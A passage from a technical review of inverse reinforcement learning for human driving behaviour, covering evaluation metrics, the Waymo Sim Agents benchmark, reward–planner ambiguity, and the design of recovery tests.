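The match also applies only to the paths used in fitting. For example, the candidate plans that Huang and colleagues use all start from recorded positions. Once a model drives on from its own earlier positions, its totals are no longer guaranteed to match.

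The gap between a model's hard-braking rate and the human rate on held-out drives is evidence about the model, but measuring it reliably takes enough drives. If 20% of 100 held-out human drives contain a hard brake, that figure has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a researcher couldn't reliably say whether a model that brakes hard in 22% of drives is better than one that does so in 25%.

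The comparison with other methods may also be unequal, because MaxEnt IRL has an advantage on its own features, just as behavioural cloning has on negative log-likelihood. A fairer test would include quantities that the reward leaves out. Steering a simulation towards the test statistics causes a similar problem. *REARL* (2026) describes a system that tracks how far simulated traffic departs from real traffic in speed, spacing, time gap and lane-change rate, and intervenes during the rollout to reduce the difference. A good match on those four quantities then shows that the interventions worked, but testing whether the traffic had become more realistic would require other quantities.

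### Action and outcome rates

An *action rate* is the share of moments at which a person or model takes an action, and an *outcome rate* is the share of rollouts that end in a given way, such as a win or a collision. Matching one doesn't guarantee matching the other. In the crossing game, the time-to-collision rule reproduced players' action rates, but its rollouts almost never ended in a successful crossing.

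Pooling people can also hide errors, because an overestimate for one player can cancel an underestimate for another. In Kim and colleagues' crossing game, SC-AIRL's pooled success rate was off by 7.8 percentage points and behavioural cloning's by 13.6, a lead of 5.8 points for SC-AIRL. When each player was compared with the model fitted to that player, the average gaps were 17.8 and 19.0 points, which reduces the lead to 1.2 points.

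Collision rates are especially easy to improve for the wrong reason. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that a policy can bring the rate down to zero by never moving. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) notes that simulators that don't keep adding new cars also get inflated safety scores, because they have fewer encounters in which a collision could happen.

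Lu and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to steer simulated drivers towards lower speeds. An early version of their model responded six times as strongly as the final one, but it did so by leaving 76% of the cars almost stationary. They therefore report the share of stalled cars and the average speed alongside the response.

### What averages and separate distributions hide

Suppose half of the recorded drivers keep a one-second gap to the car ahead and the other half keep a three-second gap. A model that always keeps a two-second gap matches their average exactly, although no recorded driver behaves that way.

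Adding the squared gap as a second feature reveals the error, since its average is 5 for the drivers and 4 for the model. But another model could match the drivers' averages on both features by keeping a gap of two seconds half the time, 0.59 seconds a quarter of the time and 3.41 seconds the rest. That model would follow dangerously closely a quarter of the time.

Comparing whole distributions avoids this. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average amount by which one set of values must move to become the other. For two equally large samples of one quantity, a researcher can compute it by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between values of the same rank. The distance between the model that always keeps two seconds and the drivers is one second, because every value has to move by one second.

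Even an exact match can mislead if the distribution pools everyone's behaviour. A model in which every driver switches between one and three seconds produces the same overall distribution as the recordings, in which each driver keeps to one or the other.

A model can also get every variable right and the combination wrong. Suppose half the recorded drivers travel at 20 metres per second with a one-second gap, and half at 30 metres per second with a three-second gap. The model pairs the higher speed with the shorter gap instead:

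| | Recorded drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 m/s | 1 s gap (20 m) | 3 s gap (60 m) |
| At 30 m/s | 3 s gap (90 m) | 1 s gap (30 m) |
| Average distance to the car ahead | 55 m | 45 m |

The model's speeds and time gaps each match the human distributions, but the model follows closely specifically when it is driving fast. A researcher could detect this by comparing distances in metres, which combine the two variables, or by applying the energy score to speed and gap together.

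A close match on some variables is also weak evidence of a close match on others. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and recorded accelerations and jerks in nuPlan. The simulator Nexus had a smaller distance than GUMP (0.318 against 0.472) but more collisions (27% against 24%).

### How the Waymo challenge scores simulated traffic

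The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public benchmark run by Waymo, a self-driving car company. It compares distributions scene by scene, using recordings that entrants can't see. Each simulator receives a map and about one second of real traffic, and must continue the scene for eight seconds with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It does this 32 times per scene. The road users must respond to one another every tenth of a second, so a simulator can't plan all eight seconds in advance.

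Only one real continuation exists for each scene, so the benchmark measures how probable that continuation is under the simulated ones:

1. For each road user and each quantity, such as speed, sort the simulated values into the bins of a histogram.
2. Look up the share of simulated values in the bin that contains the recorded value.
3. Average the logarithms of these shares over time and convert the result back into a geometric average probability, between 0 and 1.
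4. Take a weighted average over the quantities and then average over scenes.

Montali and colleagues treat the moments within a scene as interchangeable, because a simulated car may brake realistically without braking at the same time as the real one. Suppose a recorded car spends four seconds in one speed bin and four in the next. Even a simulator that copies the recording 32 times scores only 0.5 for speed, because half its values are in each bin. One that always stays in the first bin scores about 0.006 if there are ten bins. (It would score zero, but the benchmark adds 0.1 to the count in each bin.)

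However, the speed score ignores order, so a car that waits for four seconds and then drives off scores the same as one that drives off first and then waits.

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the current version dates from 2025 and uses ten quantities. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration), and three describe interactions (collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time to collision). The other three are leaving the road, distance to the road's edge and passing a red light. The red-light measure is new in this version. The published scores fit a weighting of 20% for motion, 45% for interactions and 35% for the map and traffic lights.

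### Leading scores and reference points

Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Entrants can submit to the test set only three times every 30 days, which limits how much they can tune on it. The first three rows below come from a comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, whose own simulator is AutoWorld. The last two come from Lu and colleagues.

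| | Overall | Motion | Interactions | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| Copying the recording | 0.8330 | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 |
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |

The score for copying the recording comes from a 2024 paper and may predate the latest changes to the measures. It is still a rough upper limit, and the leading scores are close to it.

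The three leading simulators are nearly tied, and none of them was built to recover people's rewards. AutoWorld imitates recorded traffic using predictions from laser scans, DecompGAIL is a form of GAIL for many road users, and SMART-R1 improves an imitation model with reinforcement learning. The choice of scenes affects the score more than which of the three is used. AutoWorld scored 0.7746 on validation scenes selected for their interactions.

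The ranking also differs from a ranking by displacement error. In the same comparison, the simulator LLM2AD had the smallest best-of-32 displacement error but ranked eighth of nine on overall score.

Better reference models than constant velocity are available. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a widely used simulator with rule-based drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.68 for self-play, which trains a policy by letting it drive among copies of itself, and 0.725 for self-play with regularisation. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 in the same study, even though it collided more and completed fewer of its tasks.

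An inferred reward that scored 0.65 would therefore be unimpressive, although far ahead of constant velocity. A proper comparison would score all the models on the same version and the same scenes.

### What an IRL study can borrow

The benchmark scores policies, so a good result can't by itself be credited to a reward. The score can depend heavily on how a policy is run. Montali and colleagues tested one trained network that always followed its most probable plan. It scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. If the network had been built on an inferred reward, the same reward would have received both scores.

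The amount of randomness in a model's predictions also affects its score. Sampling 32 varied futures from a network scored 11% better than repeating its most probable future 32 times. Adding random noise to the constant-velocity model raised its score from 0.287 to 0.324, even though the noise contained no information about the road. Researchers comparing two rewards should therefore use the same planner, planning interval and amount of randomness for both.

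With those settings fixed, an IRL study can use the benchmark's scenes, histograms and published reference scores. *TerraZero* (2026) shows that this works for policies trained without demonstrations, including one trained on nuPlan maps and scored on Waymo's scenes. For a study of driving style, the separate scores would be more useful than the total, because speed, acceleration and turning make up only a fifth of it.

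Lu and colleagues distinguish policies from rewards. They describe each simulated driver by weights on safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, and make the probability of a behaviour grow exponentially with the weighted total, as in MaxEnt IRL. But they explicitly do not claim that the weights recover the driver's underlying preferences.

### Asking people whether behaviour looks human

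Montali and colleagues do not report testing whether people find higher-scoring traffic more human. Researchers could test this by showing judges a clip and asking whether it came from a recording or a simulator. Judges who could not tell the difference would be right about half the time.

Judges might notice errors that separate histograms miss, such as a car that brakes only after the danger has passed. They would also notice a model that always keeps a two-second gap, if they knew that real drivers keep a gap of either one or three seconds.

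Judges are much less able to notice wrong frequencies. Suppose the driver from the earlier examples overtakes 80% of the time, while a model of her always overtakes. A judge who knows both rates and sees one clip does best to call it simulated if it shows overtaking and recorded otherwise. With equal numbers of recorded and simulated clips, that judge is right about all the simulated clips and a fifth of the recorded ones, or 60% overall. A hundred independent judgements would barely distinguish this accuracy from guessing, but counting the overtakes in the same clips would easily reveal the difference in rates.

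People may also prefer traffic that is better than real traffic. Several entrants in the 2023 challenge searched for simulated futures with as few collisions as possible. Montali and colleagues observe that this agrees with human preferences but removes part of the real distribution, which includes distracted drivers and close calls. Judges asked which clip shows better driving would therefore favour a different model from judges asked which clip is real.

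## Separating the reward from the assumed way of deciding

Likelihoods, trajectory errors and traffic statistics all score predicted behaviour, which depends on both the reward and the planner, the assumed way a person turns rewards into actions. A good score therefore applies to the reward and planner together, and an error in one can hide an error in the other.

In the earlier example of the driver behind the lorry, pulling out gave her a reward of −1 and then 8 for the open road, while staying behind gave her 0 and then 2. With β = 0.693 and a discount factor of 0.5, a driver who considers both steps overtakes 80% of the time. If she actually considers only the first step, pulling out looks worse by 1, and she overtakes 33% of the time.

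A researcher who assumes that she considers both steps has to explain the 33% through the reward. Given the other three numbers, the researcher must conclude that the open road is worth 2 to her, no more than another stretch behind the lorry.

| | Value of the open road | Steps considered | Overtaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driver | 8 | 1 | 33% |
| Researcher's model | 2 | 2 | 33% |

On this road, the researcher's model would get a perfect score on every measure described so far. But if a dashboard display prompted the driver to think one step further ahead, she would start overtaking 80% of the time, and the researcher's model would not predict this change.

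### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without assumptions about the planner, observing a policy cannot rule out any reward. They treat a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward.

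A less trivial case involves two opposite descriptions of a driver who overtakes:

- She wants to reach the open road, and she chooses the best actions for getting there.
- She wants to avoid the open road, and she chooses the worst actions for avoiding it.

The second description replaces R with −R and p with a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before using it. The two minus signs cancel, so both descriptions give every action the same probability in every situation.

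Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows the person's whole policy, so more recordings would not help. Watching her in more environments might not help either, because a planner that reverses rewards can do so in all of them. This problem is worse than the ambiguities of scale and shaping, which leave the best policy on a given road unchanged. If a machine tried to serve the driver by maximising the second reward, it would always keep her behind lorries.

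Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not exclude such descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation down. The reversed description needs only a few extra symbols, so it is about as simple as the original. Some empty descriptions are simpler still. For instance, a researcher can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. That takes little more than writing down the policy, which any description that fits must encode.

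A realistic description would have to be longer, they argue, because it must specify people's biases in detail. It isn't enough to know that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay. The description must also say why the effect appears stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, unlike the theorem about planners, and it depends on using a reasonable programming language. (In a language built for the purpose, a single symbol could stand for the realistic description.)

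### How assumptions and varied data narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be inferred. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that, given a few of them, the rest can be inferred from the data.

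The weak assumption that the driver chooses better actions more often than worse ones rules out the reversed description. The soft-optimal rule makes this assumption whenever β is positive.

Varied data can then separate the remaining planners. Suppose the researcher assumes that the driver considers either one step or two, and the same number on every road. On a second road, the open stretch begins so soon that she receives its value in the first step and nothing afterwards. Staying behind the lorry still brings 0 and then 2.

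- If the open road is worth 8 and she considers one step, pulling out is worth −1 + 8 = 7 and staying is worth 0. She overtakes 99% of the time.
- If the open road is worth 2 and she considers two steps, pulling out is worth −1 + 2 = 1 and staying is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. She overtakes 50% of the time.

A few dozen decisions on the second road would be enough to show which explanation is wrong, because that road changes the delay before the reward, which affects a short-sighted driver differently from a far-sighted one. A thousand more recordings on roads like the first would not help, because the two explanations are indistinguishable there.

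This argument depends heavily on the assumption that foresight stays constant, which may be false. Kim and colleagues' models of road games, discussed earlier, let foresight vary between situations. Such a model could explain the driver's behaviour on the second road by changing the driver's foresight and leaving the value of the open road at 2.

### What a wrong planner does to the inferred reward

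Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, give the example of Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Working gives her a reward of −1, and the researcher wants to infer her reward for finishing. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a perfectly rational Alice would work either on the first day or never.

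One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random mistakes. A second also allowed hyperbolic discounting, so the work could seem more unpleasant on the day itself than it did in advance. After Alice had put off the task for six days, the first model gave a very high probability that she didn't care about it. The second never produced that result, because someone who cares a great deal may still put off an unpleasant job. When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour.

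A wrong assumption about what a person knows can similarly lead to the wrong inferred reward. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes she knew the opening hours would infer that she wanted a walk rather than a coffee.

Such errors may barely lower held-out accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her actions. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the work leads to it could easily score lower. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on day 100, and giving those special attention.

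#### Harmless and harmful errors

Some errors in the assumed planner are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine which wrong assumptions would still lead to an adequate reward if the researcher had unlimited data. Their stricter standard of adequacy requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and their weaker one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

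A wrong β passes the stricter test under either version of the soft-optimal rule, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The Boltzmann-rational version also passes the weaker test when the person's real choices don't follow the exponential formula, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions are the most likely. Assuming that people always choose perfectly is not robust to any planner error.

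Inverse reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to errors in the assumed discount factor and effects of actions. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong assumption about either removes the guarantee, even under the weaker standard. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that a reward inferred under slightly wrong assumptions is not guaranteed to rank policies much as the true reward does, although they had earlier written that it "presumably" would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring differences due to potential shaping and scale, with 0 meaning that they rank all policies identically. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance cannot be guaranteed to fall below 0.5, a value they describe as very large.

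Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose the driver's real discount factor is 0.50, she overtakes 80% of the time, and the researcher assumes a factor of 0.49. The method returns a reward of 150 for pulling out, followed by −300 one step later, and a reward of 0 for staying still, followed by 2 one step later.

- With a factor of 0.49, pulling out returns 150 − 147 = 3 and staying returns 0.98, which gives an overtaking rate of 80%. The reward appears to fit perfectly.
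- With a factor of 0.50, pulling out returns 150 − 150 = 0 and staying returns 1. A driver who really had this reward would overtake only 33% of the time.

A sensible method would probably never return such large, opposing numbers, because most methods penalise large weights or build the reward from a few features. Skalse and Abate note more generally that their results describe the worst case, and that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of it. For example, if only one kind of step carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But a restriction helps only if the person's true reward satisfies it.

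They also prove that a tiny change in the policy can correspond to a very large change in the reward. A driver who overtakes 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to one who overtakes 49.9% of the time. A researcher would need about a million decisions before 50.1% was two standard errors from 50%. A planner error too small to affect any score could therefore reverse the inferred preference.

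### Inferring how far people reason about one another

When people interact, the planner must also include their expectations of each other. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) studied this in Pac-Man and in lane merging. They argued that inferring how deeply people reason about others gives rewards that better explain their behaviour.

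Their planner is called *quantal level-k*. A level-0 player treats everyone else as a stationary object and maximises immediate reward. A level-1 player assumes that the others are at level 0, predicts what they will do, and plans a response. A level-2 player assumes that the others are at level 1, and so on. Players at level 1 and above choose by the soft-optimal rule, so they sometimes make mistakes and expect others to make them too.

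Suppose one driver is in the main lane and another must merge in front of her. If the main-lane driver is at level 1, she expects the merging driver to move without allowing for her reaction, so she may brake. A level-2 merging driver expects her to brake, so he may go. A level-1 merging driver with the same reward would not expect her to brake and might wait. An observer who ignored the levels could mistake his waiting for a stronger concern about safety.

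Nobody can see a driver's level, so the method infers it during training. All levels start equally likely. After each action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the levels that made the action likely. The method then adjusts both players' reward weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeats the process. It assumes a driver's level stays the same throughout one interaction.

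Tian and colleagues compared this method with two others, which are also forms of MaxEnt IRL but fix the planner in advance:

- *PR2-MaxEnt IRL* assumes that everyone reasons at level 1.
- *LF-MaxEnt IRL* assigns one driver the role of leader and the other the role of follower. It infers each driver's reward separately, and treats the other car's recorded path as known.

All three methods used the same reward features. In Pac-Man, these were safety from the ghost, closeness to the nearest dot and the number of dots left, with corresponding features for the ghost. In the driving task, they were progress, comfort and safety. Sharing the features strengthens the comparison because no method could do better by having a richer description of what people might want.

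### Measures for artificial players and human drivers

The experiments with artificial players covered both Pac-Man and merging. Tian and colleagues chose the players' rewards by hand, which allowed a direct check that is impossible with people.

| Players | Measure | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability that the learned model gives to the recorded actions |
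| Artificial | Pearson correlation | How close the learned and true feature weights come to a straight-line relationship |
| Artificial | Spearman correlation | How well the learned and true weights agree in rank order |
| Human drivers | Log-likelihood | As above |
| Human drivers | Trajectory score | Average distance between generated and recorded paths |
| Human drivers | Decision score | Share of "yield or not" decisions that match the recording |

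Tian and colleagues generated 30 interactions in each of the two artificial environments. The players followed the quantal level-k planner, with randomly chosen levels, so the new method assumed the correct planner and the baselines assumed wrong ones. The new method recovered weights that correlated strongly with the true ones. Tian and colleagues say that the comparison with the baselines "mainly serves as a sanity check", which is fair, because the experiment shows that the algorithm works when people reason as it assumes but can't show whether they do.

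The correlations are also computed from very few numbers, because each player has only three feature weights. With three weights, a random ordering matches the true ordering one time in six, and a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling both players' weights gives six numbers, but the threshold is still 0.81.

Correlation also misses errors that matter. Suppose a driver's true weights are −1, 0 and 1, and a method returns 9, 10 and 11. Both correlations are 1, but the driver dislikes the first feature and ignores the second, whereas the inferred weights describe a driver who likes all three almost equally. Comparing the ratios between weights, or the behaviour the two sets of weights produce, would reveal the difference.

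### The results for human merging

For the test with people, Tian and colleagues used recordings of forced merges from INTERACTION, a public traffic dataset, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. Each method used its own inferred rewards and its own planner to generate both drivers' paths in the test interactions.

| | Trajectory score (lower is better) | Decision score (higher is better) |
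|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 0.93 |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 0.60 |

The new method's paths were 38% closer to the recordings than the level-1 baseline's and 55% closer than the leader-follower baseline's. One test case suggests why. Both human drivers sped up at first, then the main-lane driver slowed slightly and the merging driver went ahead. Under the level-1 baseline, both drivers began by yielding to each other, until the approaching end of the lane forced the merging car to move. Under the leader-follower baseline, each driver adapted to the other's recorded path, and the merging car wrongly gave way. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose a complex case, so it doesn't show how often the baselines fail.

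They also report that the new method gave the human data a higher likelihood. Their curves cover the interactions used in training, so the curves measure fit and not prediction. The training objective averages over levels inferred from the whole interaction, so it also includes the hidden-variable bonus derived earlier.

Tian and colleagues note that these curves show their method already ahead in the earliest rounds of training, which they attribute to its greater flexibility. None of the methods had learned much about the reward at that stage, so the early lead must come mostly from the planner or from the way each method calculates its likelihood.

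#### How much 15 interactions can show

The decision scores correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 15, if each interaction contributes one decision. Tian and colleagues call their method significantly better but report no significance test.

A *sign test* can show how strong the evidence could be. It uses only the interactions that one method got right and the other got wrong, and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven, in either direction, if each method were equally likely to be the right one. The best case for the new method is that it was right wherever a baseline was right. The split against the level-1 baseline would then be three to none, which has a probability of 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. Against the leader-follower baseline it would be five to none, which gives 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Neither result reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and any other pairing of the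 answers would give weaker evidence.

Counting both drivers' decisions would double the sample size but overstate the evidence, because one driver's choice to go is closely tied to the other's choice to yield. At the same success rates, 30 test interactions could have produced six wins and no losses against the level-1 baseline, which would give a probability of 0.03.

The trajectory scores might contain stronger evidence, since distances distinguish near misses from large errors. For a sign test on the distances to be significant, the new method would have to be closer in at least 12 of the 15 interactions. The averages alone can't show whether it was, because a few very bad paths could account for much of the difference.

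#### Whether the rewards are better

Even a conclusive result would not show that the new method had inferred better rewards, because each method's reward was tested with that method's own planner. The level-1 baseline could have inferred the right weights for safety, progress and comfort and still produced a deadlock, because it assumed that both drivers reason at level 1.

The inferred weights differ between methods. Under the new method, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the main-lane driver cared more about progress and comfort. Under the level-1 baseline, both drivers cared mainly about safety and comfort. Under the leader-follower method, the main-lane driver emphasised either safety or progress, depending on the method's random starting weights.

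Tian and colleagues prefer the first account because it fits the experience that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about drivers in general, not a measurement of these drivers' preferences. The assumed planner matters greatly, since the same 30 interactions make the main-lane driver look careful under one assumption and hurried under another.

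The study does support the narrower conclusion that, in this sample, a model that inferred reasoning levels reproduced unseen merges more closely than two models that fixed the drivers' reasoning or roles in advance. This is a reason to try the first model for simulating merging traffic.

### Crossing every reward with every planner

A better experiment would test each inferred reward with every planner. Suppose method A uses a fixed planner and method B infers reasoning levels. The researcher freezes both rewards and runs each with both planners on the same held-out interactions. With invented decision scores, the result might be:

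| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred by A | 70% | 90% |
| Reward inferred by B | 70% | 90% |

In the full table, switching from A's planner to B's adds 20 percentage points with either reward, while switching rewards adds nothing with either planner. The usual comparison includes only A's reward with A's planner, at 70%, and B's reward with B's planner, at 90%, so a reader could wrongly attribute the difference to B's reward.

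If the rows had been 70% and 70% for A's reward and 90% and 90% for B's, the whole gain would have come from the reward. In real results, the effect of changing the reward will often depend on the planner. Suppose A's reward scores 70% with planner A and 60% with planner B, while B's reward scores 62% and 90%, so that each reward works well only with the planner used to infer it. Switching the planner first and the reward second attributes −10 points to the planner and +30 to the reward. Switching them in the opposite order attributes −8 points to the reward and +28 to the planner. There is then no single way to divide the 20-point gain between the two, probably because each reward partly compensates for the errors of its own planner.

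A crossed table needs some care:

- The rewards may differ in scale, so the researcher should refit β for every cell on validation data. Otherwise a good reward may fail only because the other planner makes its choices too random or too rigid.
- A row with random or zero reward weights shows how much each planner achieves without any inferred preferences. If planner B scores 85% with random weights, a score of 90% says little about the reward.
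- The planners should differ in ways that matter. A reward that does well with five planners, all of which assume perfect knowledge of the road, may still be wrong about a driver who often fails to check her mirror.

This design would suit Tian and colleagues' study well. The three methods share the same features and differ in only a few weights, so pairing each planner with each set of weights would give a table of nine cells. Running the level-inferring planner with the level-1 baseline's weights would test directly whether the new weights help.

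#### Matching flexibility and tuning

The crossed table separates the reward from the planner, but planner B could still do better because it is more flexible. It allows a different level for each driver in each interaction, whereas a fixed planner applies the same model to everyone. A fair baseline would have similar flexibility that doesn't involve reasoning about others. For example, it could treat every driver as level 1 but use Bayes' rule to infer which of several types each driver belongs to, with some types more consistent in their choices than others. If this baseline did as well as planner B, the advantage would come from allowing for differences between drivers, whatever those differences were.

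The leader-follower baseline could be strengthened in the same way. It assigns the roles before training, and Tian and colleagues point out that recordings in which the drivers take the opposite roles can bias the inferred reward. Inferring the roles from the data would remove this source of bias and show whether levels describe drivers better than roles do. The Arctic shipping study used a similar matched control, giving its shared reward the same neural network as its vessel-specific one.

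Equal tuning matters especially for the leader-follower method, whose weights ended up in two clusters. Averaging the clusters could produce a driver that matches neither, so it is better to choose the run with the best validation score.

#### A missing comparison in the road games

In Kim and colleagues' road games, SC-AIRL and standard AIRL learned similar rewards, which suggests that SC-AIRL's better predictions came mostly from its policies. The same experiment, training SC-AIRL's four policies on standard AIRL's reward, would test this directly.

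The street-crossing game also shows that a reward can be misleading when read without its planner. Kim and colleagues sorted the situations into ten groups by the part of the road and the closeness of the cars. Both methods inferred rewards that favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten groups. But the players waited more often than they moved forward in six groups, and SC-AIRL's policy did so in four.

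Stepping forward can be attractive in itself and still be a bad idea because of what happens next, so the rewards alone don't show that the players never wanted to wait. The policies learned to wait by considering later steps, and training also included a hand-written penalty for collisions. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the inferred reward as a description of a player within one game, and don't claim that it is the player's true reward or would remain valid if the game worked differently.

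### Holding the goal fixed and changing the model of error

Researchers can also separate the reward from the planner by using a task whose goal is known. If every model uses the same reward, differences in their predictions must come from the planner.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, did this with human play in Overcooked, a game in which two players earn points by cooking and delivering soup in a shared kitchen. Real players often repeat a mistake, such as taking a poor route to the stove, but the soft-optimal rule treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones.

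Suppose a model gives a player a 30% chance of taking the longer route on each trip, independently of earlier trips, and the player takes it ten times in a row. The model gives this sequence a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and its prediction for the eleventh trip is still 30%. A second model assumes that 30% of players always take the longer route and the rest never do. It gives the same ten trips a probability of 30%, and after the first trip it predicts every later one correctly. Both models assign players the same goal and the same overall rate of mistakes.

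Laidlaw and Dragan's model applies the second principle to far more possibilities. It assigns probabilities to whole policies, favouring those that earn more points, and updates these probabilities as it observes a person playing. They report that it predicted human play about as well as models trained by imitation, while using much less human data. Because the goal was fixed, this result supports their account of human error but does not show whether the same method could infer an unknown goal. The model also assumes that the players wanted points, although some may have cared about keeping out of their partner's way.

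Later studies have changed other parts of the planner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) inferred a shared reward and a separate discount factor for each person. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) limited how far ahead their model plans a route. According to Kim and colleagues, a ten-step limit predicted routes at least as well as unlimited planning. If two planners this different predict about equally well, we can't tell from a good held-out score which of them people use.

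*Estimating Cognitive Biases with Attention-Aware Inverse Planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers biases in what people pay attention to. Suppose a driver passes very close to a cyclist. Standard IRL, which assumes that she saw him, would infer that she cares little about cyclists' safety. An attention-aware model allows for the possibility that she cares but didn't notice him.

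This extra possibility makes the model more realistic but brings back the original ambiguity, since carelessness and inattention can produce the same path. The researcher needs situations in which the two lead to different behaviour. Inattention is the better explanation if the driver leaves plenty of room for cyclists with bright lights and passes close only to those who are hard to see, but probably not if she passes just as close to the brightly lit ones.

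## Checking inferred rewards against a known or independently measured goal

Pairing each reward with each planner can show whether the reward or the planner improves a model's predictions, but not whether the reward is correct. Checking that requires some knowledge of the goal from outside the recorded behaviour. Researchers know an artificial agent's reward completely because they choose it, but for people they have to rely on substitutes such as a game's score or a questionnaire.

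### Recovering parameters and recovering models

In a *parameter recovery* test, a researcher chooses a reward, simulates an agent who acts on it, runs the IRL method on the simulated behaviour and compares the inferred reward with the original. Repeating this with many rewards shows how much data the method needs. Suppose a simulated driver overtakes 80% of the time, so that β times the difference in Q is 1.386. From 25 decisions, even a method with exactly the right planner will typically infer a value between about 0.4 and 2.4. With 400 decisions, the range narrows to about 1.1 to 1.6. If a method can't recover weights from simulated data at the sample size of a human study, the weights it infers from that study are unreliable.

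*Model recovery* tests whether researchers can identify which of several models produced a dataset. They simulate behaviour from each model, fit every model to every simulated dataset, and count how often the model that generated a dataset scores best on it. For example, the test could distinguish the two drivers from the previous section using data from the second road, but not the first, where they behave alike.

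| Simulated driver | Identified correctly on the first road | Identified correctly on the second road, after five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One step, open road worth 8 | 50% | 96% |
| Two steps, open road worth 2 | 50% | 97% |

On the first road, choosing between them is a coin toss no matter how many decisions the researcher records.

A method can pass one test and fail the other. On the first road, given enough data, a method that assumes drivers plan two steps ahead would correctly infer a value of 2 for far-sighted drivers, so it would pass a parameter recovery test that simulated only them. It would also infer 2 for every short-sighted driver, although their real value is 8.

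### Simulated data that favour one method

Simulating only far-sighted drivers favours the two-step method over a one-step competitor, and simulating only short-sighted drivers favours the competitor. Tian and colleagues' Pac-Man comparison had this problem, since the simulated players followed the new method's own planner. A fairer comparison uses data generated by each competing method's planner and by at least one planner that none of the methods assumes.

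An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, used observations of simulated agents learning by interacting to try to recover the hidden rule that turns the agents' combined actions into payoffs. They scored the recovered payoffs separately from the fit to behaviour, because a model can predict actions well with the wrong payoffs. A version of the method that was given the wrong settings for how the agents learn, such as a wrong β, recovered the payoffs less accurately and was much worse at predicting what would happen when the researchers changed those settings.

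Part of this penalty may only reflect scale, because assuming half the true β doubles the inferred payoff differences. An and Du's error measure squares the gap between true and inferred differences without correcting for scale, so inferred payoffs that lead to the same best choices as the true ones can still score badly.

The choice of reward also affects how hard the test is. Ratia and colleagues observe that many studies place rewards at random on a grid, where a method can do well just by finding the goal square. They designed harder grids, including one where the best square lies at the end of a narrow passage beside a pit, so a method also had to learn what to avoid on the way.

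### Inverse learning error

*Inverse learning error* (ILE), mentioned earlier, is the true return lost by acting on the inferred reward:

ILE = ‖V(expert) − V(inferred)‖

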